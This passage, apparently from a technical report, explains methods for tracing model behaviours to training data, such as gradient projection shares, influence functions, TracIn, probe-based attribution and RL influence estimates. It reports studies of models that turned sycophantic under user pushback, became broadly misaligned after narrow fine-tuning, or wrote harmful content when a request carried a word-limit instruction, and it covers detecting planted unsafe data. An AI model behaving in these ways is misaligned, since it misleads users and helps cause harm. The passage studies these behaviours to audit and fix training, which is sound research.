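| Four refusals and four sets of tips | 0.5 | 0% | 8 | Large |
| Seven refusals and one set of tips | 0.33 | 0% | 5.3 | Fairly large |
| Eight similar refusals, four scored 0.97 and four 0.98 | 0.005 | 0% | 8 | Small |
| Eight refusals, all scored 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | Zero, apart from any KL or entropy term |

Only the reward spread separates the first group from the third, whose small differences may be noise from the reward model. ACR wouldn't flag the third group either, because 0.005 is 5,000 times its usual threshold. Developers can avoid some of these mistakes by calculating the safety verdict's spread separately.

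Dai and colleagues propose dividing by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards instead of the standard deviation. The sum is then exactly G for every group that isn't silent, so developers can't use it to rank the prompts.

### Gradient norms and projection shares

The developer has to calculate the rollouts' gradients to see whether they cancel out. A prompt's gradient, gᵢ, combines the gradients of all its rollouts, weighted by their advantages. Its norm, ‖gᵢ‖, is the length of this vector. The norm is correctly low for eight similar refusals with advantages of +1 and −1, because their weighted gradients largely cancel out.

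The norm doesn't show which way a prompt pushes the model. A theft request that teaches refusal and a mislabelled one that teaches compliance could have equal norms. Format, tone and length also affect the norm.

A projection share takes direction into account. If g is the sum of all the prompts' gradients at one step, then the share of prompt i is

shareᵢ = ⟨gᵢ, g⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The shares always add up to 1, because

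Σ⟨gᵢ, g⟩ = ⟨Σgᵢ, g⟩ = ⟨g, g⟩

If a model has two parameters and the gradients from a batch of three prompts add up to g = (3, 2), then ⟨g, g⟩ = 9 + 4 = 13.

| Prompt | Gradient | Norm | Inner product with g | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft request | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 9/13, or 69% |
| Privacy request | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 7 | 7/13, or 54% |
| Traveller's request | (−1, 0) | 1 | −3 | −3/13, or −23% |

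The traveller's request has a negative share because it pushes against the combined update. It can still be a good prompt, since its purpose may be to stop the other two from making the model refuse too much.

Projection shares become unstable when the gradients nearly cancel. With two gradients of (3, 0) and (−2.9, 0), the total is (0.1, 0) and the shares are 30 and −29. An auditor also shouldn't average shares over many steps, because a tiny update would count as much as a large one. Adding up the inner products instead avoids this.

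The share also measures agreement with the whole update, which may have little to do with safety. Only 5% of the tasks in Beam's reinforcement learning mixture concern safety, so a safety prompt's share would mostly reflect its agreement with the rest of the batch. Calculating the shares among the safety prompts alone would be more informative.

### Obtaining gradients for each prompt

Ordinary training never produces a separate gradient for each example, because the software adds the gradients together as it calculates them (*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, 2026). Storing them all separately would need memory proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters (*GraSS*, 2025). For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per prompt, or 16 terabytes for 1,000 prompts.

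Developers can use the structure of gradients in a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. For each token, the layer has an input vector a and a vector d, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's parameters is the sum over tokens of the outer products of d and a. Software can therefore capture these vectors during normal training and build the gradient matrix later or not at all.

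*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that does this in existing training programs, including reinforcement learning with TRL, without changes to the training loop. For T tokens, the vectors take T(Nᵢ + Nₒ) numbers and the full matrix takes NᵢNₒ, where Nᵢ and Nₒ are the sizes of the layer's input and output. If both sizes are 4,096, the vectors are smaller only below 2,048 tokens. Eight rollouts of 500 tokens exceed that, so the matrix can be smaller for a GRPO prompt. The library picks the less demanding calculation for each layer. On four H200 processors, it handled models with up to 110 billion parameters.

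Much greater savings come from random projection, or sketching, which compresses each gradient to a short list of numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. Inner products between the compressed lists are correct on average. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, sketches gradients while training runs. In the cheapest version, which covers only the last block of layers, each example takes 2 kilobytes and training slows by about 1% or less. A fuller version covers all the layers and also gathers statistics for later attribution:

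| Model | Extra training time with Traceprop | Extra time with LogIX, an older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

These timings come from supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and the Pythia-1B runs used sequences of only 128 tokens. Answers in reinforcement learning are longer, so recording the signal would take more computation, but generating those answers also takes up much of the training time, which would lower the relative slowdown.

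Sketching takes much less compute if the developer tracks only the LoRA parameters. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 has 128 times fewer parameters than the full matrix. If the developer trains only the adapter, its gradient is the complete gradient. If the developer trains the whole model, gradients for a small subset of parameters might not reflect the effect of a prompt that mainly changes the others.

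*LoRIF* (2026) reduces storage further by replacing each compressed gradient matrix of size d₁ × d₂ with c(d₁ + d₂) numbers. With d₁ and d₂ both 64 and c equal to 1, the method stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096 and still gave meaningful attributions.

Sketches work well for estimating projection shares because sketching is linear. The sketch of the whole update is the sum of the prompts' sketches, even when different processors handled the rollouts. The estimated shares therefore add up to exactly 1 even when they are inaccurate, so developers can't check the estimates by adding them up.

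The accuracy of a sketch depends on its length relative to the number of prompts. If n prompts have equally long gradients at right angles to each other, each has a true share of 1/n, and a sketch of k numbers estimates that share with a typical relative error of about √(n/k). With 512 numbers, the error is about 25% for a batch of 32 prompts and about 100% for a batch of 512. Totals over many prompts are more reliable than individual shares.

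More elaborate gradient measures don't always work better than simple ones. In Nautiyal's tests, attribution scores were no better than the plain gradient norm at finding planted backdoors and mislabelled examples.

### Momentum and Adam

Projection shares divide up the gradient, but the optimizer turns that gradient into a different change in the parameters. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter:

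m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Leaving aside small corrections, Adam moves each parameter in proportion to m/√v, where m is a running average of the gradients, called momentum, and v is a running average of their squares. With the common value β₁ = 0.9, a gradient gets a weight of 10% in m at its own step, 9% at the next and 8.1% at the one after. Even if every group at a step contributed no gradient, momentum would keep moving the model in the direction set by earlier prompts.

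The second average changes how much each parameter counts. Suppose Adam divides the first parameter's movement by 3 and the second's by 1, based on past gradients. The three gradients in the worked example become (1, 0), (1/3, 2) and (−1/3, 0), and their total is (1, 2). The shares change from 69%, 54% and −23% to 20%, 87% and −7%, so the privacy request now contributes more than the theft request.

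This calculation treats the scaling as fixed, but the square of each new gradient also changes v slightly. One prompt's effect therefore depends on the others in the batch, and the contributions no longer add up exactly. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the contributions add up again by holding Adam's state fixed within each step. The resulting estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the measured contributions, and training kept about 95% of its normal speed. For estimates that ignore Adam, the paper gives a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so the size of the error is unclear.

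Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, provide stronger evidence that the optimizer matters. They removed individual examples from the training step where they appeared, reran the rest of training, and compared the results with predictions. For Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate, accounting for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.67. At the highest rate, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.28.

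The dattri-LLM library can also calculate the direction Adam would move if a given example were the whole batch. These directions are useful for comparing examples, but they don't add up to the actual update, because each one includes all the momentum from earlier steps.

*Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (2026) notes that Adam's two averages carry information from one update to the next, so the same batches in a different order can produce a different model. This is another reason to record the step and to save the averages along with the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, at four bytes per number, the two averages take up 64 gigabytes per saved copy.

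These copies also let a developer postpone the gradient calculations. If the record includes the rollouts and their advantages, an auditor can later recalculate the gradients for a few prompts of interest. These gradients are exact only if a copy exists from the step when the prompt was used. Otherwise, the auditor has to use a nearby copy.

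## How can a behaviour be traced to examples in a fixed dataset?

A projection share shows how far a prompt's gradient agreed with one update, but not whether the prompt is responsible for something the finished model does, such as giving tips in reply to the theft request. Retraining without each example in turn would show this, but would take about 378,000 training runs for the preference data behind OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2. Data attribution methods try to estimate the result without retraining.

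These methods suit a fixed dataset, whose examples don't depend on the model being trained. Supervised examples, preference pairs and the reward model's training set are all fixed in this sense, but rollouts aren't, because the model generates them during training.

### From leaving an example out to the influence function

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise L(θ), the average over N examples of the loss ℓᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model fits example i. Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the parameters that training would have found without example i. Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, for instance as the log-probability of a set of theft tips. The effect of example i on the behaviour is then f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋ᵢ).

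In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed estimating this effect in neural networks with the influence function, an older tool from statistics. The derivation has four steps:

1. Give example i a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) = 0.
2. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε at ε = 0. The result is H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. Therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).
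3. By the chain rule, the behaviour changes at the rate −∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂). This is the influence function.
4. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so leaving one out means setting ε to −1/N. The example's effect is therefore

f(θ̂) − f(θ̂₋ᵢ) ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Without H⁻¹, this would be the inner product of the direction in which the example pushes the parameters and the direction that strengthens the behaviour. H⁻¹ shrinks the push in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters in those directions would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

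The derivation assumes that training reached a single well-defined minimum, which is not true of a language model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, notes that for neural networks the formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes roughly what would happen if a developer changed the example's weight and trained the finished model further, with a penalty for moving away from its current outputs and parameters. That can differ from what would have happened if the model had never seen the example.

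### TracIn, TRAK and a case with two examples

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the training run. If step t uses example i with a learning rate of ηₜ, the parameters move by −ηₜ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ). TracIn adds up the resulting changes in behaviour:

TracInᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ · ∇f(θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

In practice, developers calculate this sum at a few saved checkpoints instead of at every step.

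A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates how TracIn and the influence function differ. Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, which is also the behaviour we want to trace. Training on the theft request, which has the loss ½(θ − 1)², moves θ towards 1, and training on the traveller's request, which has the loss ½θ², moves it towards 0.

With full training, θ settles at 0.5. Without the theft request it would be 0, so that example's true effect is +0.5. The Hessian is 1 and the example's gradient is −0.5, so the influence function gives −(1/2) · (−0.5) = +0.25. This is half the true effect because the method takes the rate of change for a tiny change in an example's weight and applies it to removing half the dataset. With 1,000 examples of this kind, the estimate would be 0.1% too small.

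Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and takes four steps with a learning rate of 0.5, alternating between the two requests. This moves θ from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.25, 0.625 and 0.3125.

| | Theft request | Traveller's request |
|---|---|---|
| Full training: true effect | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Full training: influence function | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Four steps: true effect | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Four steps: TracIn | +0.88 | −0.56 |

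TracIn's two scores add up to the actual change in θ, but the theft request's score is almost three times its true effect. Without the theft request, θ would have stayed at 0, because the traveller's request would have produced no update. TracIn only divides up the change that occurred in the run, whereas the counterfactual also includes how removing an example would have changed the other examples' updates.

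TRAK, introduced by Park and colleagues in 2023, treats the trained model as if its output were a linear function of its parameters. It compresses each gradient with a random projection and calculates

TRAKᵢ = φ_fᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

where φᵢ is the example's compressed gradient, φ_f is that of the behaviour, and Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples. (These are gradients of the model's outputs instead of its losses.) The middle factor takes over the role of H⁻¹. If thousands of examples push towards politeness, each gets little credit for a polite answer. The last factor reduces the score of examples the model already fits, since pᵢ is the probability it gives to the correct output. TRAK usually averages the result over several models trained on different parts of the data.

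### Current tools, and a test on supervised data

A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has a Hessian with about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC, a common method, approximates it mainly with two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library that runs such methods on very large models and pre-training datasets. The library includes the first open versions of three newer methods. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run, SOURCE divides the run into segments and approximates each one, and TrackStar compares normalised, compressed gradients.

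Simpler methods can come close to EK-FAC. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared EK-FAC with the cosine similarity between gradients from the finished model, a simplification of TracIn. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly in unrelated contexts. After OLMo 3 7B was fine-tuned on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

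To calculate the gradient of this behaviour, they sampled ten answers to each question and weighted each answer by how far its score lay from the question's average, much as GRPO does. Anything that all ten answers shared, such as being in English, therefore largely cancelled out. They then removed a fifth of the training examples and retrained, with 12 combinations of random seeds for each experiment:

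| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a moderation classifier, rated most harmful made no significant difference. All the advice was bad, and harmfulness alone did not predict well which examples most affected the model's behaviour.

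The scores depended on the model. The rank correlation between two runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with other models' scores, the effect was generally smaller. A developer who wants to know which examples shaped a model should therefore calculate the scores on that model, not on one that takes less compute.

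### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair's signal fades as the model comes to separate the two answers, and the gradient of the DPO loss shows how quickly. The loss is −log σ(m), where the margin m is β times the extra log-probability that the preferred answer y⁺ has gained over the rejected answer y⁻ since the start of training. The derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), so the pair's gradient is

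∇ℓ = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺ ∣ x) − ∇log π(y⁻ ∣ x)]

| Margin m | State of the pair | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | The model has moved towards the rejected answer | 0.88 |
| 0 | Start of training | 0.50 |
| 2 | Separated | 0.12 |
| 4 | Widely separated | 0.018 |

A pair that trains the model to prefer refusing the theft request may have most of its effect early in training. By the time its margin m reaches 4, its gradient weight, σ(−m), is 28 times smaller than at the start. A plain inner product of gradients from the finished model would then give the pair a low score, while a mislabelled pair that the model still hasn't learned would keep a high one. TracIn captures the early contribution by summing over checkpoints. Cosine similarity has the opposite problem. It divides by the gradient's length, which cancels σ(−m), so a pair with a large margin counts as much as one the model has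 not yet learned.

The same weight applies to a reward model, with m equal to the difference between the two answers' scores. An auditor can use the influence function to estimate how a pair changed a particular answer's score. It is harder to connect that score to what the policy learned from it.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start with a bad answer from the trained policy and assume that the reward model scored it highly. They represent each preference pair by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the two answers, and look for a small set of nearby pairs whose weighted average matches the bad answer's features. This gives a plausible explanation but not a counterfactual one, because other pairs might have produced the same score. The preference loss also determines only the differences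 in score between answers to the same prompt, so a high score is weak evidence of why the policy chose that answer.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour to real preference data. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the request alone, but it complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Similar formatting instructions had the same effect on many other harmful requests.

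Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the internal values that a model calculates as it reads text, instead of gradients:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 that the model answered harmfully only after DPO and only with a formatting instruction.
2. For each one, they ran the answers from before and after DPO through the earlier model and subtracted the average activations. The mean of these 150 differences was the probe.
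3. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from those of the accepted answer.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its responses to harmful requests without one, so the probe captured the behaviour.

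In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The five highest-ranked prompts asked for crude or sexual comedy, or for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. An auditor who checked only pairs labelled as misinformation would have missed these examples, even though they appear to have helped teach the model to write false messages about competitors.

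Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated DPO:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
| Drop pairs from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

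Removing the pairs picked by the probe worked better than removing 30,000 random ones. It also worked better than removing pairs picked by a language model judge or by LESS, a gradient-based method, except at the smallest number of removals, where both did better than the probe. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing with the probe, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

The 84% figure comes from a less selective intervention, which dropped every pair where either answer came from one of the four models. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the top 30,000. These four models were also the most effective set to remove of the several the researchers tried.

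Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* later extended this approach to predict what DPO will teach a model before training begins, and reports an R² of 0.9 between predicted and actual changes in behaviour. In Dolci, the 260,000 preference pairs used for OLMo 3, the researchers found pairs that reward the model for answering harmful requests presented as fiction. Ai2 says this was possible because it publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire sells the tool, and the tool's fixes only partly reduced some problems, such as invented web links.

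### When no small set of pairs is responsible

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same probe method to OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and got a very different result. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with replies such as "Are you sure?" The share of answers it changed to wrong ones rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after. Removing the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change didn't reduce that share.

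Nothing in the pairs looked sycophantic. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for giving in to the user. A judge found that 5.9% of the accepted answers agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In half of the dataset, a large Qwen3 model wrote every accepted answer and a small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training a student model on these pairs with DPO gave it a sycophancy rate of 35%, but when Blank and colleagues swapped all the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

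The data as a whole caused the behaviour, but leaving out almost any single pair would have no effect. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy, so removing 60,000 pairs still left more than enough in the dataset. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teacher models with similar levels of sycophancy. For an audit, recording which model wrote each answer is therefore as important as recording the text.

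Preference training doesn't always have this effect. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) used three other tests of sycophancy on several open models and found that the behaviour came largely from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often added little. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked at three other preference datasets and found that they favoured agreement in some contexts, often where agreement was appropriate. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy fell slightly after DPO in Tülu 3, whose preference data included answers from a wider mix of models.

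### Methods that describe or match the data

Other methods summarise a dataset or find examples that resemble a behaviour, without estimating what would happen if an example were missing. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, in Anthropic's public set of 160,800 preference pairs. They compared answers to the same prompt to measure how each feature affected a reward model's score. Training on the pairs raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.

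After training, the reward model still gave a higher score to the answer the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. Some of these labels may have been wrong. Where the reward model's ranking differed from the human's both before and after training, the labelling model's choice matched the human's only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where the reward model's ranking matched the human's throughout. SEAL can help find pairs to check, but it doesn't show which ones changed the reward model.

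Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, propose DABUF, which ranks supervised examples by gradient similarity to known unsafe material. They found that a long harmful answer makes a poor target because its many ordinary words outweigh the few harmful ones. So they used a classifier to pick a few suspicious training examples, had people check them, and searched for others with similar gradients. In one test, they hid 97 unsafe examples among about 41,700 others. DABUF found such examples better than the classifiers did, and retraining without the flagged ones made the model safer. But each safety test had only 20 or 30 prompts, and they didn't compare DABUF with removing examples at random.

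*Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of an influence function whose target is a concept inside the model, and that the probe methods run more than ten times faster.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origins of emergent misalignment in pre-training using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that often correspond to recognisable themes. Strengthening one feature linked to jailbreaks made an aligned Gemma 3 model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, so the link from feature to behaviour is causal. They then searched a million web documents, and many of those that activated such features most strongly were about villains and domination.

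The link from documents to features is only correlational. The models' real pre-training data isn't public, so the documents came from a substitute collection, and no one retrained a model without them. Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't reliably produce coherent misalignment. A language model also used the documents as seeds to write new questions and answers. Training on these gave Gemma 3 a misalignment rate of 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the seeds were random documents. The documents' content therefore affects misalignment when it is turned into questions and answers, but the experiment doesn't show that the original documents created the features.

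### Removing, retraining and comparing with chance

A developer can test an attribution by removing the top-ranked examples, retraining, and comparing the result with the removal of equally many random examples. The random comparison is necessary because a smaller dataset can weaken a behaviour by itself. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mixture in different ways:

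| Method used to choose the removals | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97% | 0% |

Most of the one-third fall in misalignment with EK-FAC came from having less data, as the random row shows. The judge did best here because the bad examples were easy to recognise and enough examples were removed to cover them all. In the experiment by Paulo and colleagues, every example was bad and only a fifth could be removed, so recognising bad advice was not enough to decide which ones to remove.

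A method that finds planted examples may not work on ordinary data. Rosser and Lee also trained an OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 ordinary supervised examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing random ones. The clear exception was refusal of harmful requests. That is encouraging for safety audits, but the experiment used only 1% of the full dataset and trained only LoRA parameters.

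A model trained only on coding problems picked up most of the seven behaviours but did not refuse more often. Adding the examples that the probe or judge had ranked highest for refusal increased refusals, which confirmed the earlier result.

Each condition also needs repeated runs, because results vary between random seeds. Suppose the rate of harmful answers has a standard deviation of two percentage points across seeds. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a five-point effect like the one Paulo and colleagues found could easily be missed. With 12 runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.8 points. Removing data also shortens training, so Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps the same, and the results barely changed.

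## Does tracing still work when the model writes its own training data?

If a developer removes one preference pair and retrains, all the other pairs stay the same. Removing a rollout from reinforcement learning also changes much of the later training data, because each rollout changes the parameters of the model that writes the next ones.

Suppose a model refuses the theft request 1% of the time, so a group of eight responses has an 8% chance of containing a refusal. If one group happens to contain a refusal and the update raises the refusal rate to 3%, the next group has a 22% chance of containing one. The first refusal therefore helps cause later ones, but an inner product of gradients at the step where it occurred doesn't capture this effect.

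### Scoring one round at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by studying one round of PPO training at a time. In each round, the model generates a batch of data and then takes several update steps on it. The batch stays fixed within the round, so they ask only which items in it helped or harmed that round's update, an approach they call local attribution.

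The score depends on a target function f, which measures what the auditor cares about. Hu and colleagues use two:

f_action(θ) = log π(a ∣ s)

f_return(θ) = average of Â(s, a) · log π(a ∣ s)

Here s is a situation, a is an action and Â is the estimated advantage. The first target tracks one behaviour, such as refusing the theft request. The second rises when the model makes better-than-average actions more likely, and its average covers actions sampled at the start of the round. The score of item i is

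Iᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨∇f(θⱼ), ∇Lᵢ(θⱼ)⟩

where Lᵢ is the item's part of the PPO objective and the sum covers the steps in the round that used the item. This is TracIn confined to one round. A positive score means that the item pushed the model towards the target.

Hu and colleagues examined the items with the lowest f_return scores in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a small grid of ice without falling into a hole, to find out what makes an item harmful. Many of these items were moves away from the goal with a positive advantage, or moves towards it with a negative one. By averaging over many continuations, they confirmed that the estimated advantages were far off and often had the wrong sign. A similar case in safety training would be a set of theft tips that the grader mistook for a refusal.

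With the action target, they traced how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential items were rewarded examples of slowing down or penalised examples of doing something else, whatever the traffic. Later in training, the most influential items came from similar traffic situations. If refusals develop in the same way, the rollouts that first teach a model to refuse the theft request could come from any risk category.

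Hu and colleagues also used the scores to improve training. In each round, their method, iterative influence-based filtering, removes some of the items with negative scores and updates the model on the rest. Across six games and control tasks, it needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing random items made training worse, so the benefit didn't come from using less data.

They then trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to continue toxic text without being toxic. Filtering removed about half of the answers and cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. With filtering, the model matched ordinary training in about a third as many rounds and 17% of the total time.

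### When agreement with the batch is the wrong test

At the start of a round, ignoring PPO's extra terms, an item's gradient is Âᵢ∇log π, and the gradient of f_return is the average of these gradients over the batch. The item's score is therefore proportional to the inner product of its gradient with the whole batch's gradient, which is also the numerator of a projection share. An item scores badly if its gradient opposes those of the rest of the batch.

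This can be a problem for safety training. In the earlier example of projection shares, the traveller's request had a negative share, so the filter could remove it even though it guards against excessive refusals. Harmless tasks are a minority of Beam's safety tasks, so they could often have negative shares too. The toxicity experiment wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it had no harmless requests that the model might wrongly refuse.

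Tracing also misses errors from a grader that is consistently wrong. If the grader rewards most of the harmful answers in a batch, those answers agree with each other and get positive scores. Hu and colleagues found that their scores could become unreliable when PPO was failing to improve the model.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, use nearly the same score to filter data in PPO, GRPO and DPO, and identify a further weakness. For a batch of b items, the score of item j splits into two parts:

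(1/b) · ‖gⱼ‖² + (1/b) · Σ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, with the sum over all other items i

The first part is the item's agreement with itself, which is never negative. Suppose the traveller's request had a gradient of (−5, 0) instead of (−1, 0), alongside the theft request's (3, 0) and the privacy request's (1, 2). The batch's total would be (−1, 2), and the traveller's gradient would have an inner product of +5 with it. Its inner product with the sum of the other two gradients would be −20. A large gradient can therefore hide a strong disagreement with the rest of the batch. Jia and colleagues tested a version without the self-agreement term, which worked better in most of their experiments but not all.

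### Following a rollout through later rounds

A local score can also be wrong about the long run. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found actions that looked harmful within one round but helped the agent later. They define the quantity that an auditor would ideally want as

RL-LOO(z) = f(θ̃) − f(θ)

where θ is the final set of parameters and θ̃ is the set that training would have reached without z. Here z is one use of a training sample in one update. The definition includes everything that follows the removal, including the different rollouts that the changed model would generate.

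RL-IF estimates this quantity without retraining:

1. Reduce the weight of z slightly, by ε. Immediately after the update that used it, the parameters have shifted by ε · Δ, where Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(z), η is the learning rate, b is the number of samples in the update and ℓ is the loss.
2. At the next update, the model calculates its gradients from slightly different parameters. This changes Δ to AΔ, where A = I − (η/b)H and H adds up the second derivatives of the loss over the samples. Liu and colleagues call this the optimization effect.
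3. From the next round onwards, the model also generates different data. This adds BΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the shift at the start of the round and B = −(η/b) · Σ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ. P(x) is the probability that the model generates sample x. This is the sampling effect.
4. Continue to the end of training, replacing Δ with AΔ + BΔ₀ at each update. The estimate is ∇f(θ)ᵀΔ.

A single random choice of words can't be differentiated, so Step 3 uses the average over many possible choices, which changes smoothly with the parameters. It estimates that change from the samples the model generated.

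A model with one parameter illustrates the sampling effect. The parameter θ is the log-odds of refusing the theft request, p is the probability of refusing, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for tips. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, an average update raises θ by ηp(1 − p). If the rollouts stay the same, the second derivatives cancel on average, so A = 1 and an early change to θ keeps its size. The sampling effect is B = ηp(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which enlarges the change when refusals are rare and shrinks it when they are common.

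With many small updates, a push of size 1 that occurs at p = 10% grows or shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p):

| Refusal rate reached later | Remaining push, optimization effect only | Remaining push, both effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.11 |

The early refusal speeds up learning at first but makes little difference in the end, because the model would have learned to refuse anyway. An estimate that ignores the sampling effect misses both the early speedup and its later fading.

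Liu and colleagues prove that the sampling effect stays small under certain conditions. The gradients and second derivatives must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds since the sample's use. After H rounds, the gap between the full calculation and the one without sampling is then at most

(e^α · H^α − 1) × the product of the sizes of A over those rounds

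where α increases with the learning rate, the size of the gradients and how strongly the generated data responds to the parameters. If α is 0.01, the factor in brackets is 2.6% after five rounds and 5.8% after 100. If α is 0.5, it is already 269% after five rounds, so the theorem guarantees very little. It also doesn't cover the one-parameter example above, where the learning rate stays constant.

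To test the estimates, they removed random subsets of data from two rounds of training on Ant and HalfCheetah, which are simulated walking robots. They retrained with newly generated data and compared the results with the summed scores. In FrozenLake they removed single samples instead, and used a different correlation measure, so its column isn't directly comparable with the other two:

| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
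|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 | – |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

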